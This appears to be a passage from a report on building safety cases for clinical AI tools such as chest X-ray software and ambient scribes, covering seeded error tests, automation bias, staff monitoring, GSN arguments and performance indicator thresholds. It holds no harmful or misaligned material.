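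Removing the review would still leave human behaviour in the safety case, because the audit becomes a control and relies on an auditor to spot missed tumours. It may be a weak control. If the software wrongly clears 10 tumours among 10,000 X-rays and the hospital audits a random 5 per cent of the X-rays, the sample has only about a 40 per cent chance of including even one of the ten.

Radiologists' work also changes when software removes the normal images. Sujan and colleagues ask whether staff will lose expertise if they see only the images that AI selects. Habli and colleagues see promise in letting AI decide high-certainty cases without a recheck, but warn that these were probably the easiest, so the share of work saved may be smaller than the share of cases AI decides.

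### Can weak measurements give false assurance?

A hospital that measures error-catching badly may feel safer than it should. If a radiologist catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 88 per cent. If the tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, between 0.6 and 2.7 per cent of her reports could contain an error she missed. A safety case that gave only the middle figure of 1.5 per cent would overstate how precisely the rate is known.

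If ten radiologists together catch 140 of 200 errors, the range narrows to roughly 64 to 76 per cent, or slightly wider if they differ in skill. But the planted errors may still be easier to catch than real ones, and adding more cases would not correct that.

The objection is a good reason to report the uncertainty but a weaker reason to measure nothing, because a safety case with no measurement still assumes some catch rate, usually an unstated one. The hospital could instead calculate whether the risk would remain tolerable if the catch rate were at the bottom of the range. If it would not, the hospital needs better evidence or another control.

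Even a well-written safety case can become mere paperwork. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) notes that healthcare has borrowed other safety methods, including incident reporting systems, without always gaining the expected benefits. A hospital might likewise file a test result each year and never use it to change anyone's workload.

### Staff surveillance and gaming

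A hospital may collect radiologists' reading times, override rates and individual test scores to find out whether they still check the tool's output. A manager could use the same data to rank them, push them to work faster or decide whom to dismiss. Staff who expect this have good reason to resist monitoring, or to change their behaviour only where it is recorded.

For example, a radiologist who knew that managers worried about short reading times could leave images open after she had finished reading them. If they worried about high agreement with the tool, she could reject 5 per cent of its outputs at random. If the tool made 500 errors in 10,000 cases, she would reject about 25 wrong outputs and 475 correct ones, which would make her agreement rate look better but leave her patients worse off.

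Seeded error tests are harder to game, because a radiologist can score well only by accepting correct outputs and catching wrong ones. They also reveal more about her, so it matters more who sees the results. The hospital could use department-level results in the safety case, give each radiologist her own score privately, and keep the scores out of decisions about pay. In a department of three people, though, an average would do little to conceal individual scores.

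The hospital also can't promise to ignore an individual result. If a radiologist catches only 2 of 20 planted errors, the hospital has a duty to her patients to find out why. Staff should know before testing begins what would happen in such a case. Blame can also harm clinicians. Lawton and colleagues note that those involved in safety incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and that many feel responsible even when the organisation is at fault.

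Hospitals could also learn from specific incidents without monitoring individuals continuously. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and Labkoff (2026) propose structured reviews of AI-related errors and near misses, modelled on the morbidity and mortality meetings where doctors discuss cases that went badly. Reviewers would preserve the facts, work out how the person and the tool failed together, and assign someone to fix the cause. These reviews could explain why errors get through, but they can cover only errors that somebody noticed, and there may be few of those where over-reliance is worst.

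### Older tools and lost skills

Hospitals used computer-read electrocardiograms and prescribing alerts for years, and seldom had to prove that doctors still caught the tools' mistakes. Yet these tools also misled people. Sujan and colleagues cite a study in which wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms reduced the accuracy of doctors who weren't heart specialists from 56 to 48 per cent, and another in which faulty decision support in electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors by about a third. If it seems unfair to ask more of AI, these results are a better reason to examine the older tools too than to exempt the new ones, although a hospital with limited time should start with whichever could do most harm.

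Clinicians have also given up many skills that newer technology made unnecessary. A hospital might accept some deskilling if its X-ray tool is nearly always available. Suppose the hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day, 1 in 100 shows a tumour, and the software is down for three days a year. Radiologists then read 600 X-rays a year without it, including 6 with tumours. If their unaided detection rate fell by five percentage points, they would miss about one extra tumour every three years.

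On the other 362 days, a tool that misses 10 per cent of tumours would miss about 72. If radiologists went from finding 80 per cent of those to finding half, about 22 more would go undetected every year. For this hospital, radiologists' skill when the software is running matters far more than their skill when it is off. The two are largely the same skill, because a radiologist who has forgotten what a faint tumour looks like will miss it in both situations.

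### What if patients do just as well?

A fall in checking might do no overall harm, because clinicians who trust a tool more also reject fewer of its correct outputs. Suppose a tool reads 10,000 X-rays and is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. Sceptical radiologists who catch 70 per cent of its errors but reject 2 per cent of its correct outputs would make 340 wrong decisions, by accepting 150 errors and rejecting 190 correct outputs. More trusting radiologists who catch 40 per cent and reject 0.4 per cent would make 338, by accepting 300 errors and rejecting 38 correct outputs.

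| Radiologists | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Total errors | Total if the tool's error rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 150 | 190 | 340 | 480 |
| Trusting | 300 | 38 | 338 | 636 |

A hospital may have reason to act even though the two groups make almost the same number of errors, because the errors may not be equally serious. Accepting a wrong "no tumour" result can delay cancer treatment, while rejecting a correct one may lead to a needless scan. The trusting group would also let many more errors through if an update or a new scanner doubled the tool's error rate.

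Patient outcomes should still determine whether a tool is worth having. If total harm falls by half after a hospital introduces AI, a lower catch rate alone is no reason to switch the tool off. The hospital still needs the catch rate to know what the good result depends on and how easily it could be lost. A problem could also take a long time to show up in outcomes, because serious harms are rare, as they were in the Penda Health trial.

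### Which behaviours should the case include?

A safety case should at least cover the behaviours its claims depend on. To identify them, the hospital can ask whether each claim would still be true if people acted differently. For the X-ray tool, the claim that few tumours go undetected depends on radiologists searching unmarked areas. If junior doctors act on the marks at night, the claim that patients are safe until morning depends on what those doctors do. These claims probably don't depend on whether staff say they like the software, so the hospital can leave that out.

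This rule deals with many of the objections to including behaviour. The manufacturer need only supply the assumptions behind its own claims, and the rule gives the hospital no reason to collect data on everything its staff do.

A safety case can leave out changes in patients' behaviour if its main claim is too narrow. An ambient scribe's manufacturer might claim that the draft note accurately reflects what people said. That claim would still be true if a patient hid his drinking. The hospital needs the broader claim that doctors can safely treat patients using the notes, which depends on what patients disclose. If it copied the manufacturer's claim into its own safety case, it would overlook the risk that patients withhold information.

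The rule also overlooks what patients believe about the check. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3 per cent of patients thought an endoscopist needed to oversee the AI. If patients accept AI because they think a doctor is checking it, and the check has become a formality, they are not getting the care they agreed to, which matters even if nobody has yet been harmed.

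A hospital could catch more of these problems by also asking what people already do to keep patients safe, and whether the tool might change it. Examples include a nurse looking at her patient while adjusting a pump, and a patient telling his doctor something embarrassing. The hospital needn't measure whether every such behaviour changes, but it should write down what it assumes about the ones it doesn't measure, so that someone can question those assumptions later.

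Some changes would remain outside any hospital's safety case. A patient may stay at home on the advice of a chatbot that the hospital did not deploy, and a trainee who never learns to read X-rays without AI may do most of her work elsewhere. Regulators and training bodies would have to look for these effects across many hospitals.

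## How would monitoring results be written into a safety case?

A hospital can put monitoring results into a safety case by stating how many of the tool's mistakes the radiologists have to catch, attaching test results that support that figure, and deciding in advance which results would disprove it. Several published methods can help, though most come from outside medicine.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the claims that support it below, and the evidence at the bottom. Separate symbols show context, assumptions, and claims that have yet to be supported. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) defines the symbols and gives advice on using them.

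*Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (SCSC, 2021) describes a new way to record objections. A writer can draw a dashed arrow from counter-evidence to the claim it challenges, and a cross through any claim the challenge defeats. The standard also emphasises that drawing an argument as a diagram doesn't make it good unless people review and challenge it.

### A claim about missed tumours

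Suppose a hospital claims that its radiologists leave no more than 5 in every 100 visible tumours unreported when they read adult chest X-rays with the tool running. All figures for the tool in this example are illustrative.

The hospital has to justify that limit. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, leaves the writer of the safety case to define what "safe" means. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, suggest basing such limits on an existing system's performance, existing standards or the views of experts and users. The hospital might start with the share of tumours its radiologists missed before they had the tool.

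If *m* is the share of tumours the tool leaves unmarked, *c* the share of those that radiologists find, and *d* the share of correct marks that radiologists dismiss, the share of tumours that go unreported is

*m* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*) × *d*

With *m* at 10 per cent, *c* at 60 per cent and *d* at 1 per cent, this comes to 4.9 per cent, just below the limit. The hospital therefore needs evidence for all three figures, and evidence that its tests resemble routine work.

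| Sub-claim | Evidence (illustrative) | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool marks at least 90% of tumours | It marked 372 of 400 confirmed tumours from the hospital's archive (93%, 95% confidence interval 90 to 95) | A lower score after a software update, a new scanner or a change in patients |
| With the tool running, radiologists find at least 60% of the tumours it leaves unmarked | In a seeded error test, ten radiologists found 140 of 200 (70%, interval 64 to 76) | A lower score in a later test; rising agreement with no gain in accuracy; radiologists recognising the test images |
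| Radiologists dismiss no more than 1% of correct marks | In the same test, they dismissed none of 300 | Later scans confirming tumours that radiologists had dismissed |
| Routine work resembles the test | Logs of workload, shifts and software versions | Much faster reading than in the test; junior doctors acting on the marks before a radiologist reads the image |

Even with all three figures at the unfavourable end of their ranges, 4.5 per cent of tumours would go unreported. All three are unlikely to be that bad at once, so the calculation is cautious in that respect. But the 200 readings come from ten radiologists looking at the same 20 unmarked tumours. If those 20 happened to be easy to spot, the estimate could be too low, and adding more radiologists would not reveal it. GSN lets the hospital attach a separate argument about how far the evidence can be trusted, which is the place to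 discuss whether the test tumours resemble the ones the tool misses in practice.

A defeater can show that a claim is false, or it can remove the reason for believing the claim. If radiologists found only 90 of 200 unmarked tumours next year, the 60 per cent claim would almost certainly be false. If they turned out to have seen the test images before, the claim might still be true, but the test would no longer support it. Rising agreement is a weak defeater of the second sort, because it suggests that radiologists may have changed since the test.

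### How good does the tool have to be?

AMLAS, the York method, has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to consider human oversight and automation bias when setting requirements for the software. In their cancer-screening example, the acceptable rates of correct and false diagnoses depend partly on how closely someone checks the output.

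If radiologists using the X-ray tool found only 40 per cent of unmarked tumours instead of 60, the tool would have to mark about 93 per cent of tumours, not 90, to keep the total within the limit.

However, AMLAS covers only the machine learning component. It assumes that the requirements were set correctly and leaves the argument for this to the safety case for the whole system, so the evidence about radiologists has to go in the hospital's own case.

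*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis to find hazards in how clinicians use a tool. This is a method for identifying harm that could follow when a person or a machine acts, fails to act, or acts at the wrong time. The hazards include relying too heavily on the tool and being too averse to it. The analysis could help a hospital find sub-claims it had overlooked. But the resulting rule, that clinicians must not rely too heavily on the system, can't be tested without a numerical threshold.

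### Evidence from sepsis treatment

Festor and colleagues published a clinical example of AMLAS for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. They turned four hazards into rules they could check against intensive care records. One hazard was giving a patient with low blood pressure little or no fluid and none of these drugs.

Doctors made one of the four hazardous decisions at 21,489 of the 984,269 points in the records, or 2.2 per cent. The original AI would have recommended one at 20,079 points. After the researchers retrained it with a penalty for such decisions, that number fell to 18,929, which was 12 per cent below the doctors' total. Some of the doctors' decisions may have been deliberate, such as keeping blood pressure unusually high after a bleed around the brain.

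This is good evidence about what the software recommends, but it doesn't show whether a doctor would stop a dangerous recommendation. Some of the same researchers tested that later in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients and six recommendations, two of which were unsafe. The researchers had written all the recommendations.

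Doctors said that if a machine were about to carry out the recommendations, they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe ones (95 per cent confidence interval 75 to 91) and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations, but that figure also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion, so it is accurate only if the senior doctor would have stopped the treatment.

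In a safety case, this result could support a claim that doctors can recognise dangerous doses when they first use the tool, but not that they still do so a year later. The doctors had no time pressure, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have made them easier to reject. *From model failure to system harm* argues that the aim should be appropriate reliance under realistic workloads and error conditions.

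The simulation also revealed a possible defeater missing from the X-ray example. When the nurse argued for the AI's unsafe recommendation, two junior doctors who had planned to stop it changed their minds. A radiologist working alone in a test might likewise do better than one whose colleagues keep telling her the software is usually right.

### Thresholds and owners

UL 4600 requires manufacturers to keep checking their safety cases with safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator links a measurement and a threshold to a specific claim. The claim is false if the measurement crosses the threshold, but it may also be false when the measurement doesn't, because an indicator won't detect every violation.

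Lagging indicators record past harm or failures, while leading indicators are meant to warn of serious harm before it happens. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. For the X-ray tool, the number of tumours later found to have been visible on old X-rays is a lagging indicator, and a seeded test score is a leading one.

The hospital could use the following illustrative thresholds.

| Measure | Owner | Reviewed | Investigate if | Act if |
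|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked tumours found in the seeded error test | Lead radiologist for AI | Yearly and after major updates | Fewer than 134 of 200 | Fewer than 120 of 200 |
| Share of confirmed tumours the tool marks | Hospital AI team, with the manufacturer | Every six months and after updates | Below 92% | Below 90% |
| Share of confirmed tumours that were visible on an earlier X-ray but unreported, over 12 months | Lung cancer lead | Quarterly | Above 4% | Above 5% |
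| X-rays read per hour | Department manager | Monthly | 10% more than in the test | 25% more than in the test |
| Agreement, charted separately for marked and unmarked X-rays | Clinical safety officer | Monthly | CUSUM chart crosses its limit | Never on this measure alone |

For the seeded error test, 134 is the lowest score whose confidence interval stays above 60 per cent, and 120 is a score of exactly 60 per cent. If radiologists' true rate stayed at 70 per cent, chance alone would take the score below 134 about one year in six, but below 120 only about one year in a thousand. If the true rate fell to 60 per cent, the score would fall below 134 about 97 per cent of the time, leading the hospital to investigate, and below 120 about half the time, leading it to act. An investigation should therefore be inexpensive enough for the hospital to tolerate some false alarms.

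*Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests that software could warn the people responsible when a measure goes out of bounds. They would still need the time and authority to act on the warning.

Ratiu and colleagues also propose monitoring the indicators themselves, by looking for serious failures that occurred without any of the earlier warnings. If the lung cancer lead found that 7 per cent of tumours had gone unreported while the seeded test score stayed at 70 per cent, the test images might be too easy, or radiologists might be trying harder in the test than at work.

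### Why can't an agreement chart settle the claim?

The agreement chart has no action threshold because it isn't a safety performance indicator for this claim. Crossing the chart's limit does not make the claim false, since improvements in the software can also raise agreement.

A steady chart doesn't support the claim either, because tumours are rare. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example of why. An AI judge (a model that grades another AI system's output) and a group of clinicians each label 100 AI-written notes as safe or unsafe. They agree on 90 notes, but the judge passes five unsafe notes and fails five safe ones. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 90 per cent of them. If only five are unsafe, it has caught none, although agreement is still 90 per cent.

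Agreement is more informative when it is charted separately for marked and unmarked X-rays. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* separates scans this way and discusses a substantial fall in disagreement on scans where the AI reported a blood clot. A similar fall for the X-ray tool would mean that radiologists were dismissing fewer of its marks, but it would be little evidence of whether they were finding the tumours the tool had left unmarked.

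The UK government's listing of *Newton's Tree's Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, which is installed at two NHS trusts, gives the example of a patient who suspects that a clinician relied too much on AI. According to the listing, a dashboard showing rising agreement between clinicians and the AI could support an investigation. This use is reasonable as long as nobody treats the chart as proof against the clinician.

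To find out what a rise in agreement means, the hospital could bring forward the next seeded error test and reread a random sample of X-rays on which the radiologist and the tool agreed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend the same kind of sample for AI judges, because both sides may have made the same mistake, and say reviewers should not see the judge's verdict. If agreement has risen but the test score has not fallen, the hospital can record the challenge in its GSN diagram with the reason for rejecting it. If the score has fallen below 120, the test result is enough to defeat the claim without the chart.

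### What should follow an alarm?

The hospital should usually begin with a targeted case review. Another radiologist could reread 300 X-rays that the tool left unmarked and the first radiologist reported as clear, all from patients who have since had a CT scan. These patients aren't typical, so the review can't measure the overall miss rate. But it may show that the missed tumours have something in common, such as lying behind the heart or appearing on X-rays that were read at night or after the tool was updated.

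If radiologists tend to stop searching once they have checked the marks, the manufacturer could hide the marks until radiologists have recorded their own readings. The earlier test results would no longer apply to the tool in use, so the hospital would have to repeat the seeded error test.

Retraining suits a narrower problem, such as radiologists not knowing that the tool often misses tumours behind the heart. For the safety case, the hospital needs to show that the radiologists score better after retraining on images they haven't seen before. Attendance at a training session doesn't count as evidence.

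Restricting how the AI is used changes the main claim, because the claim applies only to a stated use. The hospital might switch the marks off at night, or have a second radiologist read unmarked X-rays from heavy smokers. Ratiu and colleagues describe similar responses for driverless cars, such as reducing their speed, keeping them out of certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet.

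Withdrawal is harder to justify in a hospital than on the road. A parked car is unlikely to hurt anyone, but radiologists still have to read X-rays when the tool is switched off. If they found only 30 per cent of the tumours the tool left unmarked, about 8 per cent of all tumours would go unreported, well above the limit. But if the same radiologists would miss 20 per cent when working alone, withdrawing the tool would leave patients worse off. The hospital would do better to add a second reader, or to return to an earlier version of the software if an update caused the problem. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for such a reversal in advance. The hospital should also measure radiologists' unaided performance before it has to decide whether to withdraw the tool, because otherwise it won't know which choice is safer.

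### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case that is never updated with test results soon stops describing the department accurately. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses the term "practical drift" for a system's departure from its approved baseline during operation. It proposes using operational data to work out how the risk has changed, whether safeguards can be relaxed, and what needs to change in the system and its safety case. The paper mainly addresses how to measure the change in risk.

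Suppose radiologists find 120 of 200 unmarked tumours in the second year's test, and nothing else has changed. The confidence interval for their detection rate is now 53 to 67 per cent. On the best estimates, 2.8 per cent of tumours go unreported, but the share rises to 5.6 per cent if every figure is at the unfavourable end of its range. The main claim may well still be true, but the evidence no longer supports it with the margin it had at launch.

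The hospital should update the safety case with these figures and investigate. It could run a larger test to narrow the range, or add a safeguard while it looks for the cause. It should raise the limit to 6 per cent only if it has a reason that would have been just as good before the test.

Good results could justify relaxing a safeguard. For example, after several years of scores above 80 per cent, the hospital might run the full test only every two years. It would still need to test after major updates, because the earlier scores came from different software.

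### A shorter example for an ambient scribe

For an ambient scribe, the hospital's main claim might be that doctors can treat patients as safely with the scribe's notes as they did without them. The claim depends on what patients say as well as what the software writes.

| Sub-claim | Evidence today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients can refuse the scribe without getting worse care | Consent records from some hospitals | Comparisons of the care that refusers and other patients receive |
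| Patients disclose as much with the scribe as without it | Surveys, mostly about what patients say they would do | Comparisons of what similar patients actually said |
| The draft includes the important facts that someone said aloud | Comparisons of drafts with transcripts in a few settings | Reliable rates of dangerous omissions in routine use |
| Doctors correct dangerous errors before they sign | Records of what doctors edit | The share of errors they correct |
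| Doctors act on what the note records | A study that found more recorded symptoms but no increase in treatment | Whether patients were better or worse off |

In a GSN diagram, the hospital should mark the sub-claim about disclosure as undeveloped, which means it still needs support. A survey in which patients say they would be just as open is not enough to remove the mark.

Current AI judges seem poorly suited to checking thousands of a hospital's notes for omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs did only slightly better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. They also cite an audit of three commercial scribes in which changing the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. For now, clinicians would have to check a sample of notes against the recordings.

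Ethical assurance methods can help with the sub-claim about refusal. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and Lim, 2023) reports interim findings from an ethics assurance case for Dora, an AI voice agent used in telemedicine. Its argument pattern covers how a system distributes benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* combines social, ethical and technical arguments in a case for the whole system. The hospital could use either approach to argue that patients can refuse freely, but neither provides evidence about what patients leave out when they agree.

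The hospital could start to fill that gap by surveying patients anonymously after visits with and without the scribe. For example, the patient safety lead might review the results every six months, investigate if the share of patients who withheld something was 3 percentage points higher with the scribe, and restrict use of the scribe if the difference reached 5 points. Until it has results, the hospital could leave the scribe off by default in sexual health and addiction clinics, where patients may have the most to withhold.
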